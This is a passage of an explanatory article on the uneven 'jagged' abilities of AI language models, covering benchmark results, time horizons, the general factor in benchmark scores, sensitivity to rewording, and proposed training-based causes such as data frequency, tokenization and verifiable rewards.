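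Questions like the car wash one, in which an object has to be at the destination, were the hardest group for 12 of the 14 models, with an average of 61.5%. The viral question therefore pointed to a real weakness but exaggerated its size. Even the 84.2% comes from questions that Li and colleagues wrote to mislead, so the rate for ordinary requests could be much higher.

### Once or every time

Someone handing a task to a model needs to know whether it can do the task and, more importantly, whether it will succeed this time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures both to some extent with its time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus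 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The gap between the two horizons matters more here than the exact figures, which are uncertain. The plausible range for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty, and METR has since revised its tasks and estimates.

The gap depends on how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR assumes that the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. The log-odds are 1.39 at 80% success and 0 at 50%. The model's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is 3.4 doublings below its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its log-odds fall by about 0.41 per doubling. At 95% success the log-odds are 2.94, which puts the 95% horizon 7.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, at about two minutes. This is a crude extrapolation, far from most of the tasks,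 and could easily be wrong by a large factor. But it explains how a model can sometimes complete half a day's work and still need checking on a job of a few minutes.

Some models make the same errors on every run. In Wunderlich's test, 38 of the 53 models gave the same answer in all ten runs. In the Ruby on Rails results, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once and failed 5 of its 63 runs. If each task had three runs, the task it never solved accounts for three of the failures, and the other two came from one or two tasks that it solved on some runs. That would leave 18 or 19 tasks that it solved every time.

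Three successes in a row are weak evidence of dependability. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed three times in a row 73% of the time. Even Wunderlich's ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of 80%, which would produce that result about one time in nine. To be 95% sure that a model fails less than 1% of the time, one needs about 300 successes with no failures. Few people watch a colleague do the same job 300 times before trusting them with it, and they seldom need to.

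### Named gaps close quickly

The fastest improvement came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People solve all of them. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a score of 1% doesn't mean a model solved 1% of the games.

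When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. The ARC Prize Foundation published the September result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

On the same day, the foundation also measured 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, the figure in OpenAI's announcement. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and manages what it can remember. The 62.7% comes from a standard harness that is the same for every company's model, so it is the right figure to compare with the earlier ones. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. The 37-point difference suggests that some failures are due more to the combination of model and harness than to the model itself. People who use the model through another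 company's app can't assume it will do as well there as it did in OpenAI's software.

It is harder to tell whether closing a gap removes jaggedness or moves it somewhere else. Stanford HAI reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. A month later the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, and the best model scored 0.5%. The drop seems to suggest that jaggedness moves, but the foundation designs each version to defeat current models. A low first score therefore mainly shows that capable designers could still find easy tasks that models fail, and doesn't show that such tasks remain as common as before.

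A model could learn from the attention given to the car wash question that "drive" is the safe reply to any such question. It would then pass the famous test and fail a new one, such as whether to drive 50 metres to the car wash to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair differ in one small detail, which changes whether people prefer the more demanding option, such as driving, or the easy one. In one pair, the detail is whether the object to move is a couch or a lamp.

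| | Chose the demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |

The usual kind of test contains only the questions in the first column, and on it Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score and looks better than people. With both columns, it falls from first to fourth among the ten models, because it never missed a necessary condition but often applied one that wasn't there. This is what one would expect if part of the gap had moved rather than closed. The gap can also close, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters on both columns. The human scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed. They tested the models available in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

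The original weakness also remained. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models chose the demanding option only 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tyres fitted to the car, they chose to drive 46% of the time.

Attempts to fix this weakness with better prompts have had mixed results. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a template that makes a model write down the situation and the task before it answers. In 17 of 20 trials, the model wrote a task about getting the car to the car wash and then chose "drive". In the other three, it wrote about getting the person there and got the answer wrong. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the template worked in all 100 trials on its own. Inside a long set of instructions that a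 commercial product might use, it worked in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. Li and colleagues tried similar instructions on their pairs and found no reliable improvement in 11 of 12 comparisons. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering made it choose the demanding option more often when that option was unnecessary.

Better evidence would come from a large sample of tasks that nobody chose for their difficulty to AI, such as a random draw from the things people actually ask for, with a human score for each. Researchers could keep the sample secret and run every new model on it. If jaggedness is shrinking, the share of tasks on which models fall far behind people should decline with each generation. If it is only moving to different tasks, that share should stay about the same. Evidence that is easier to collect would be the time a skilled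 test designer needs to find a new task that nearly everyone can do but the best model can't. The quick succession of ARC-AGI tests would be much more informative if their designers had recorded how many ideas they discarded.

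## Does a model's general score predict its success on a given task?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and companies usually announce a new model with its scores on many of them. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A user might draw three conclusions from a high score: that the model will beat lower-scoring models on some new task, that it can do tasks easier than those it has already done, and that it will answer a question correctly regardless of wording. There is strong evidence that high-scoring models beat lower-scoring ones on most benchmarks, but much weaker evidence for the other two conclusions.

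### Models that do well on one benchmark do well on others

Spearman's method also works on models if one treats each model as a pupil and each benchmark as a school subject. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did this with 591 models and 12 tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and history. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on different mental tests. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

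Models' scores correlate more strongly across tests than people's do, partly because of the tests used. Benchmarks often have hundreds of questions, so luck affects the scores less than on a short test for people. On the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the models' average correlation fell to 0.63. The 12 tests were also more alike than the ones psychologists usually give people, because none measured spatial ability. People's scores on verbal tests alone correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, not much lower than the models' 0.63.

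Later analyses also found one large factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined 77 models that had not been trained to follow instructions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) had complete scores for only 19. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind the index.

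| Analysis | Data | Variance explained by the first factor | What the second factor picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | Knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models | Nearly 80% | Mathematics and coding |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | No second factor |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | School word problems and coding, as opposed to harder mathematics and science |
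| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half | Multi-step tasks on a computer, as opposed to vision and advanced mathematics |

The shares differ partly because the analyses cover different models, which the *ADELE technical blog* gives as one main reason why such analyses disagree. Epoch AI points out that a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so a wide span of release dates raises the correlations between benchmarks. A narrow span lowers them, as range restriction does among hired workers.

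Krakauer's results fit this, but they come from few models. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks. Among models released after September 2024, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering, it explained 64%. The later group had only four models, so the general factor may not have weakened.

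A general score is useful for choosing between models. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two of different kinds. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that the model that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about 75% of the time. This figure is probably lower for two models released in the same month.

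The second factor can matter when models have similar general scores. Epoch AI calls the one in its analysis "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. These models do better at multi-step computer tasks than expected from their general scores, and worse at video and very hard mathematics. GPT-5 is at the opposite end. The factor is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding. Someone who wants a model to operate office software should therefore check scores for similar work as well as the overall ranking.

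Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, performance on all the tasks depends on a single ability, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But for a task that no developer has worked on, a high general score would be a good predictor of success only under the deep explanation.

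Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Ruan and colleagues' results are some evidence against that explanation. They predicted GPT-4's scores on multi-step agent tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks, using a relationship fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. But the prediction relied mainly on coding skill, so it may show only that skill at one kind of computer work carries over to another.

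### Why a general factor cannot rank tasks

Suppose that three models take one set of questions that people find hard and another that people find easy.

| Model | Score on the hard questions | Score on the easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 70% |

Every model scores exactly 10 points lower on the easy questions than on the hard ones, so the two columns correlate perfectly. A factor analysis would miss this drop. Krakauer, for example, first rescales each benchmark by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. The average is 60 on the hard questions and 50 on the easy ones, and the standard deviation is 20 on both, so both columns become −1, 0 and 1. A single factor then explains 100% of the variance.

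Model C is the best choice for either set of questions, and choosing by general score would correctly select it. But its general score doesn't justify giving it an untested task just because the task looks easier than those it has done. A user who had seen C get 80% of the hard questions right might expect it to get nearly 100% of the easy ones right, but it would get 70%.

Epoch AI's index ranks benchmarks by difficulty, but it estimates difficulty from the models' own results. A benchmark that nearly all people find easy can therefore rank as very hard. Finding out whether a task that looks easy is easy for a model requires comparing people's and models' results question by question.

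### Questions people find hard

Real models are more predictable than the three in the example. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting text. They asked people how likely the average person was to fail, and used the answers to calibrate simple measures of difficulty, such as the number of letters in an anagram. With few exceptions, the models got fewer answers right as difficulty rose.

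Almost none of the models had a range of easy questions that they could be relied on to answer without mistakes. The exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. These models date from 2020 to 2023 and did not reason at length before answering, so the error rates are out of date.

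Some errors on easy questions are also caused by flaws in the benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a hand check of questions in older benchmarks that models had nearly mastered, and attributes most of the errors on most of these benchmarks to wrong answer keys or badly written questions. On one benchmark, removing the faulty questions cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

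*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collected 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam from 2014 to 2025, along with the share of examinees nationwide who got each one wrong. That share explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across questions when they answered at once, and 18% when they reasoned first. The points examiners assigned to each question explained only 15% and 5%, respectively.

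A share of 18% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 between how hard questions are for people and how hard they are for models. If both kinds of difficulty follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true, the question that is easier for people will also be easier for models in about 64% of pairs. That is better than chance, but a weak basis for deciding whether to give a model a task.

The link between human difficulty and model errors is weaker for models that reason, partly because the best of them make almost no mistakes. With reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, equivalent to failing two of the 339 questions. The questions are public, so models could have memorised some of them, but GPT-5 did no worse on the exam held after its training data ended. A user can give such a model any question of this kind, hard or easy, but faces more risk on tasks where its success rate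 is lower or unknown.

Park and colleagues also claim that two models with the same score can differ in whether they fail on the questions people find hardest or easiest. As evidence, they measure where reasoning helps most. They calculate how much reasoning reduces the share of the hardest questions on which the model's error rate is higher than people's, then subtract the corresponding reduction for the easy questions. The result was +24.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that reasoning helped it more on the hard questions, and −4.0 for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

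This doesn't quite establish the claim, because the measure also depends on how the model does without reasoning. Suppose two models end with a share of 10% on both the hard and the easy questions. If one began at 100% on the hard questions and 80% on the easy ones, and the other began at 100% on both, the first gets 90 − 70 = +20 and the second gets 0.

Of 204 questions that fewer than 60% of examinees got wrong, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B answered 11 correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did the same on four. Extra reasoning can therefore make a model miss some easier questions, though the numbers are small.

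Several other comparisons also give correlations of about 0.5 in magnitude. In *RIDE* (2025), difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems correlate −0.52 with models' average accuracy, so models tend to do worse on problems rated as harder. In *HUME* (2025), people's and models' scores correlate 0.52 across 19 combinations of a text task and a language. Because this compares scores on whole tasks, it doesn't show whether people and models fail the same questions within a task.

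Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less agreement. They used Rasch's formula to estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of models, then compared these estimates with labels such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The best correlations were 0.56 and 0.49, and many were near zero or negative. But these labels are poor substitutes for a count of people's errors, because a question with a long answer, for example, is not always hard for people. The Korean figures are therefore better evidence of how far people and models agree about which questions are hard.

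Word puzzles suggest why people and models only partly agree on which tasks are hard. In *The Shared Word* (2026), both did better on Dutch puzzles with familiar answers, while most other features of the puzzles had little to do with accuracy. But *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words such as "data" and "papa" that people found easily in spelling puzzles but models missed more than 92% of the time. The models knew these words but had trouble retrieving them under the puzzle's rules. Models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard (an average correlation of 0.46) more than any of them agreed with people, though the two comparisons use different units.

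People who delegate work to a model can be misled if they assume that it will do badly on the tasks that people find hard. For example, a school might have its teachers mark the answers that are hard to judge and give the rest to a model. It would probably identify the hard answers by whether human markers disagree on them. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that models do not necessarily mark those answers badly, and that they can struggle with answers that people mark consistently. This is only indirect evidence about difficulty, since markers may disagree because the marking guide is vague rather than because the answer is hard to judge.

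### The same question in other words

Zhou and colleagues describe how a model that adds 50-digit numbers might still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but "3913 + 92 =" right. People who can do a sum in one form can nearly always do it in the other, so a user has little reason to check both.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how common such changes are. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and used automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. Human reviewers agreed with these checks on 92 to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. The 13 models tested always chose the most probable next word, so none of the variation was due to random sampling.

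Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but results on individual questions changed much more. On TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% on the original questions and 52.7% when each question was scored by the most common result across all its versions. The two scores were close because gains and losses cancelled out, but the results differed on 16.5% of the questions. In the worst case, the results differed on about 23% of questions, and 47% of the sets of versions contained conflicting results.

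Some of these changes are less serious than they sound, because the factual benchmarks counted declining to answer as a separate result. On SimpleQA, the other factual benchmark, GPT-3.5's result changed for 21.8% of questions. It was right on only 9.1% of the original questions, and on 6.8% when judged by its most common result, so at most 15.9% of questions can have changed between right and not right. The rest changed between a wrong answer and no answer. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, both from 2025, and more recent models may be more consistent.

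Models differ in how well success on one instruction predicts success on similar ones. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with the rate of success on all ten slightly different versions of an instruction. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of 96% and succeeded on all ten versions 88% of the time, while Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40%.

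If GPT-5 had a 96% chance on each version regardless of how it did on the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It actually passes all ten 88% of the time, so its failures cluster on the same instructions, and success on one version is good evidence of success on another. The same calculation for Qwen3-32B gives 16%, compared with an actual rate of 40%. Its failures also cluster, but a user who has seen it succeed once still has to check the next version.

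Larger models generally seem to be more consistent. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the correlation between accuracy and consistency across reworded questions is 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones. The correlation can be negative because a poor model can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency is a sign of skill only in models that are already fairly accurate.

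Users can try to find a wording that works and keep using it. Zhou and colleagues tried 15 natural wordings for each of their five kinds of task and found that some led to fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones. Someone who tests wordings only on hard examples, assuming the model will get the easy ones right, could choose one that makes it worse at them.

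## What makes AI skill uneven, and will it even out?

Researchers look for the causes of jaggedness in training, because that is where a model gets its skills. They point to what the training text contains, how software splits it into pieces, which skills developers reward, which human abilities leave little trace in text, and which calculations a model learns only in part. Several of these can contribute to the same mistake.

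### What the training text contains

An LLM learns by predicting text, so it gets the most practice with whatever is common in its training text. It is hard to show how much this matters by comparing finished models, which differ in many ways besides their text. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, therefore trained small models from scratch and changed only the text. They measured how well a collection matched a test by word frequency alone:

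mismatch = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of the words in the test, and P(w) is its share of the words in the training text. A word that makes up one in 1,024 words of the training text counts as 10 bits, and one that makes up one in 2,048 counts as 11. So a mismatch one bit lower means the test's words are, on average, about twice as common in the training text.

On all eight tests in Kim and colleagues' main comparison, models did better when their training collection matched the test more closely. On two of the tests, an older collection with a poorer reputation was the best match and beat two newer ones. But collections differ in more than vocabulary, so they then filtered a single collection, keeping the documents that best matched seven tests, and trained each model on the same amount of text. Accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of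 closer match. Average accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend, so choosing text to suit some skills left others unchanged. These models answered by picking the most probable option, which ties their performance more closely to their training text than a chatbot's would be after further training.

Training a model to reason weakens this dependence on text but doesn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on ciphers that move each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so the content of the message shouldn't matter, but o1 was right 92% of the time when the decoded message was probable text and 47% when it was improbable. The same team had predicted this effect for LLMs in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), because a model trained to predict text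 leans towards probable text even when a rule fixes the answer.

McCoy and colleagues also compared common tasks with rare versions of them. Earlier models were much worse at making an acronym from the second letter of each word than from the first. o1 scored 99.9% on one version and 100% on the other, but it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare one. It also sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order, but it did worse in reverse when the researchers made the task harder by having every word begin with "i".

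Easy cases can also be rarer than hard ones in training data. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a puzzle in which the player must put a grid of 15 sliding tiles in order. The training data was a million randomly scrambled boards, each written out with the moves that solve it. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards but failed on a board one move from the solution, where it assigned probabilities of over 97% to its first wrong moves.

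Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data probably contained no easy starting boards. Every training example ended with the last move of a solution, but the model had seen that move only after a long series of others. It had not learned the rules in a way that worked from every starting board.

Ordinary text may have a similar bias, because people seldom write down what every reader knows. Many web pages discuss whether to walk or drive a short distance, but hardly any explain that a car wash requires a car. This is a guess about the text, but it fits how models' answers to the car wash question depended on the distance.

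### How software splits the text

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. A model that receives "strawberry" as two or three numbers does not receive the individual letters and has to learn the spelling from other text. This would explain why models used to miscount the letters in that word. It may also explain why they missed words such as "data" in spelling puzzles, since short, common words are usually single tokens. A decimal such as 9.11 may reach the model in pieces, with 11 as a separate token, which could lead the model to treat 9.11 as bigger than 9.9.

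Karpathy (2026) says in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that developers have since patched the strawberry error. Models may have learned only that one answer, though. Tokens explain few failures outside spelling and arithmetic. The car wash question, for example, doesn't depend on how software splits words into tokens.

### Rewards for what a program can check

After learning from text, most leading models go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can score code by running tests on it.

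Karpathy argues in *Verifiability*, a November 2025 post, that the frontier is jagged mainly because models can practise some tasks and not others. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score. Fixing a bug meets all three conditions, but advising a family on whether to emigrate meets none, because the family moves once, the result takes years to appear and nobody can score it automatically. Skill at such tasks has to come from imitating text or from what Karpathy calls the "neural net magic of generalization".

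Clock reading doesn't fit this argument well. A program can draw a million clocks and check every answer instantly, yet the best models still misread many of them. Karpathy's 2026 talk adds a second condition that would explain this. He attributes jaggedness to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", because developers build training for skills that customers pay for, such as coding. He thinks chess improved so much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because someone at OpenAI decided to add many chess games to the training text.

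The second condition lets the argument fit more cases but makes it harder to test. Developers keep most details of their training secret, so anyone can explain a weakness afterwards by saying that the labs didn't care about it. Comparisons within one field are more convincing because the developers' interest is roughly constant there. Karpathy gives an example from coding, where tests check that a program works but not that it is simple. He finds that models write working code that is bloated and awkward, and that they could not simplify a short program of his however often he asked. This is one programmer's experience, but it is what his argument predicts.

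Part of what people call jaggedness is a difference between products. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's view that people who joke about AI have often tried a free voice assistant, while people who are impressed by it use the most expensive coding models.

### Abilities that leave little trace in text

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes jaggedness to human abilities that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, and names six of them. A published proof, for example, seldom records the author's doubts or failed approaches.

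| Ability | What it involves | Weakness in AI, according to Mineault and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Judging what one can do and noticing when a plan is failing | Models overestimate their abilities |
| Cognitive flexibility | Changing strategy when the rules or the feedback change | Models repeat strategies that have failed |
| Lifelong learning | Acquiring new skills from little experience | Models need retraining on large datasets |
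| Abductive reasoning | Leaping from observations to a new explanation | Examples are too rare to learn from easily |
| Social and common-sense reasoning | Predicting how objects and people will behave | Models' picture of the world is incomplete or wrong |
| Emotional intelligence | Recognising feelings and responding suitably | Some replies are tone-deaf or manipulative |

For example, they asked three leading models to build a web page for practising three chess positions that the player should be able to win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but the positions were most often illegal. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, kept producing bad positions after repeated feedback, although the page already used a chess library that could have checked them.

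Mineault and colleagues also classified the 37 benchmarks that developers reported when they launched GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that few tested the abilities in the table. This is evidence that developers neglect these abilities, but not that the neglect causes the failures. The ARC-AGI series has become less convincing as one of their examples of missing flexibility, because models improved quickly on its latest version in 2026.

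Their most specific evidence concerns long tasks. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute, its 80% time horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). From METR's data, they calculate a ratio of about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. If a task is four times as long as one completed half the time, their curves imply success rates of about 6% for a constant risk of failure, 17% for the models and 32% for people.

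Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed about the same. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models make fewer mistakes per step but have not become better at recovering from them, which people can do. This inference looks shaky because the human figure probably mixes people of different skill. A group of experts who nearly always succeed and novices who nearly always fail would also show a slow decline in success rate, even if nobody recovered from a mistake. The ratio also varies between individual models, and METR's November 2025 estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 put it at 0.09.

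One proposed remedy is to train models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain recordings. The first step would be to collect about 500 hours of this data to find out whether the approach works.

### Calculations learned only in part

A model may also fail because it has learned only part of a calculation that the task requires. This is hard to establish in a large model, because nobody knows exactly which calculations it performs. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, a preprint from October 2026, therefore built a task in which every step is known:

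1. A board consists of four records. Each record puts a weight into one of five slots.
2. In the first layer of the task, one adds up the weights in each slot.
3. In the second layer, only the total in slot 1 counts. A total of 12 or less makes the board Low, 13 to 23 makes it Neutral, and 24 or more makes it High. A High board turns a hidden switch on, a Low board turns it off, and a Neutral board leaves it alone.
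4. If the switch is off, the next board is Low with probability 1/2, and Neutral or High with probability 1/4 each. If it is on, the probabilities of Low and High swap.

If slot 1 receives weights of 2, 3, 4 and 4, the total is 13 and the board is Neutral. The right prediction then depends on whether the last board that was not Neutral was High or Low, so a network needs both the total and a memory of earlier boards. Tsiokos trained small networks to predict the next board's category and never told them to add up the slots.

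He then used probes to test what the networks had learned about the first layer. A probe is a simple program that tries to read a quantity, here a slot's total, from the numbers inside a trained network. The probes read the slot 1 total correctly on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, which are not needed for the prediction, the success rate fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe still read those totals on about 38% of boards, so the information was still there but harder to read. When Tsiokos changed the task so that all five slots mattered, the rate was 88–95% for every slot.

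The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average. But on the worst of 576 test sequences that Tsiokos constructed, their probabilities were off by about 0.25, the same error as if they had the switch the wrong way round. The networks also misread some boards, for example treating a Neutral one as Low. In a later set of runs, three networks misread 473 boards between them. Of these, 433 had slot 1 totals within one of a boundary, although such boards make up only about 4% of all boards.

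Misread boards explain at most about half of the wrong predictions that Tsiokos examined. Of 162 selected sequences from the later runs, 42 had errors above his limit. The network had misread the current board in 20 of these. Three involved its memory of earlier boards, and he could not explain the other 19. Giving networks the exact totals also didn't remove every failure. All three networks given the totals met his criteria in one study, but only two of three did in another and one of three in a third.

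Other experiments changed how the totals reached the part of the network that makes the prediction. The table shows how many of the 24,435 boards each of three networks misread.

| Totals available to the prediction | Boards misread |
|---|---|
| The network learned to compute them but did not pass them on | 331, 725, 637 |
| The network learned to compute them and passed them on | 117, 43, 39 |
| Exact totals, as numbers | 317, 121, 10 |
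| Exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value | 0, 0, 2 |

The first two rows show that a network can hold a nearly correct result and fail to use it. The last two show that the same information can be easy or hard to use depending on its form. Further training can also destroy a skill. Tsiokos took a network that added up every slot correctly and continued training it on predictions alone. After a single adjustment, it got 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right in three runs. With adjustments a tenth of the size, it got at least 1,468 right, so the damage depends heavily on the settings.

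A small task like this can show that training on final answers is enough to produce uneven skill, and that a low average error can hide the unevenness. It can also separate causes that overlap in a large model. For instance, Joshua Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) attributes jaggedness to gaps in what a system has covered, but the networks in the table differed in their errors despite having the same training data.

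The task can't show how often any of this happens in an LLM. The networks have a different design and only about 40,000 adjustable numbers, while an LLM has billions. Tsiokos ran each experiment only three times, and the test sequences were built to expose failures. The task also has no order of difficulty for people, so "jagged" here means only that good average results hide particular failures.

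Tsiokos says it remains to be tested whether the same holds in larger systems. There are hints that it might. Nouha Dziri, whose team gave LLMs logic puzzles with many steps, told Quanta Magazine that on hard tasks the models may "do an approximation, and that approximation can be wrong". The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes how researchers led by Xiaoyan Bai and Chenhao Tan looked inside models that fail at four-digit multiplication and models that succeed.

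### Two forecasts

Developers tend to close particular gaps quickly once they know about them. People disagree about whether this will eventually make AI skill even.

Karpathy supplied the main argument for unevenness, but he is optimistic that AI skill will even out. He thinks that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and suggests that a panel of LLMs could judge writing. He sees no fundamental obstacle to models learning good taste in code, and says the labs haven't done it yet. Mineault and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary AI research may remove jaggedness before data from neuroscience can help.

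Tools are another way to even out skill. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting a model run computer code, which would decode a cipher equally well whether or not the message is probable. But a tool helps only if the model uses it when it should. The chess page had a library that could check the positions, but the models still produced illegal ones.

AI skills may stay uneven because training resources are limited and developers direct them at what they can measure and sell. Shu and Wei (2026) formalize this argument in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. Their theory predicts that making a model bigger need not even out its skills if the training goal stays narrow, and that neglected skills can recover if developers train for them explicitly. It is also difficult to design good rewards for tasks that are hard to check. The Decoder reported in spring 2026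 that OpenAI had not released its rumoured "universal verifier", which would score answers in any field. LLM judges may also share the weaknesses of the models they judge, so a judge that wrongly recommends walking to the car wash to get a car washed would reward a model for the same mistake.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes current training methods as a sign that models still can't learn on the job as people do. Labs pay an industry to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, whereas people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that this advance training will be pointless if models soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they don't.

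Higher scores on well-known tests can't settle the question, because they are consistent with both forecasts. A secret sample of everyday requests would show whether jaggedness is shrinking, but the forecasts differ most about easy tasks that no developer has a reason to train on, such as sliding puzzles that start one move from the solution. If skill is evening out, each new generation's scores on these tasks should rise along with its coding scores. If skill grows only where developers direct training, coding scores should rise while scores on these tasks lag until someone publishes the tasks. A program should be able to check the answers, so that nobody can blame a low score on the marking. A second set that people have to judge, such as simplifying a working program, would show whether tasks that are hard to check fall further behind.

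The results for o1 are a small piece of evidence of this kind. OpenAI had little reason to train a model to make acronyms from second letters, yet o1 did this almost perfectly, while earlier models had struggled. This suggests that reasoning training improves performance on some neglected tasks, though the remaining gap on improbable ciphers suggests that the improvement is uneven.

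## What happened when consultants relied on GPT-4?

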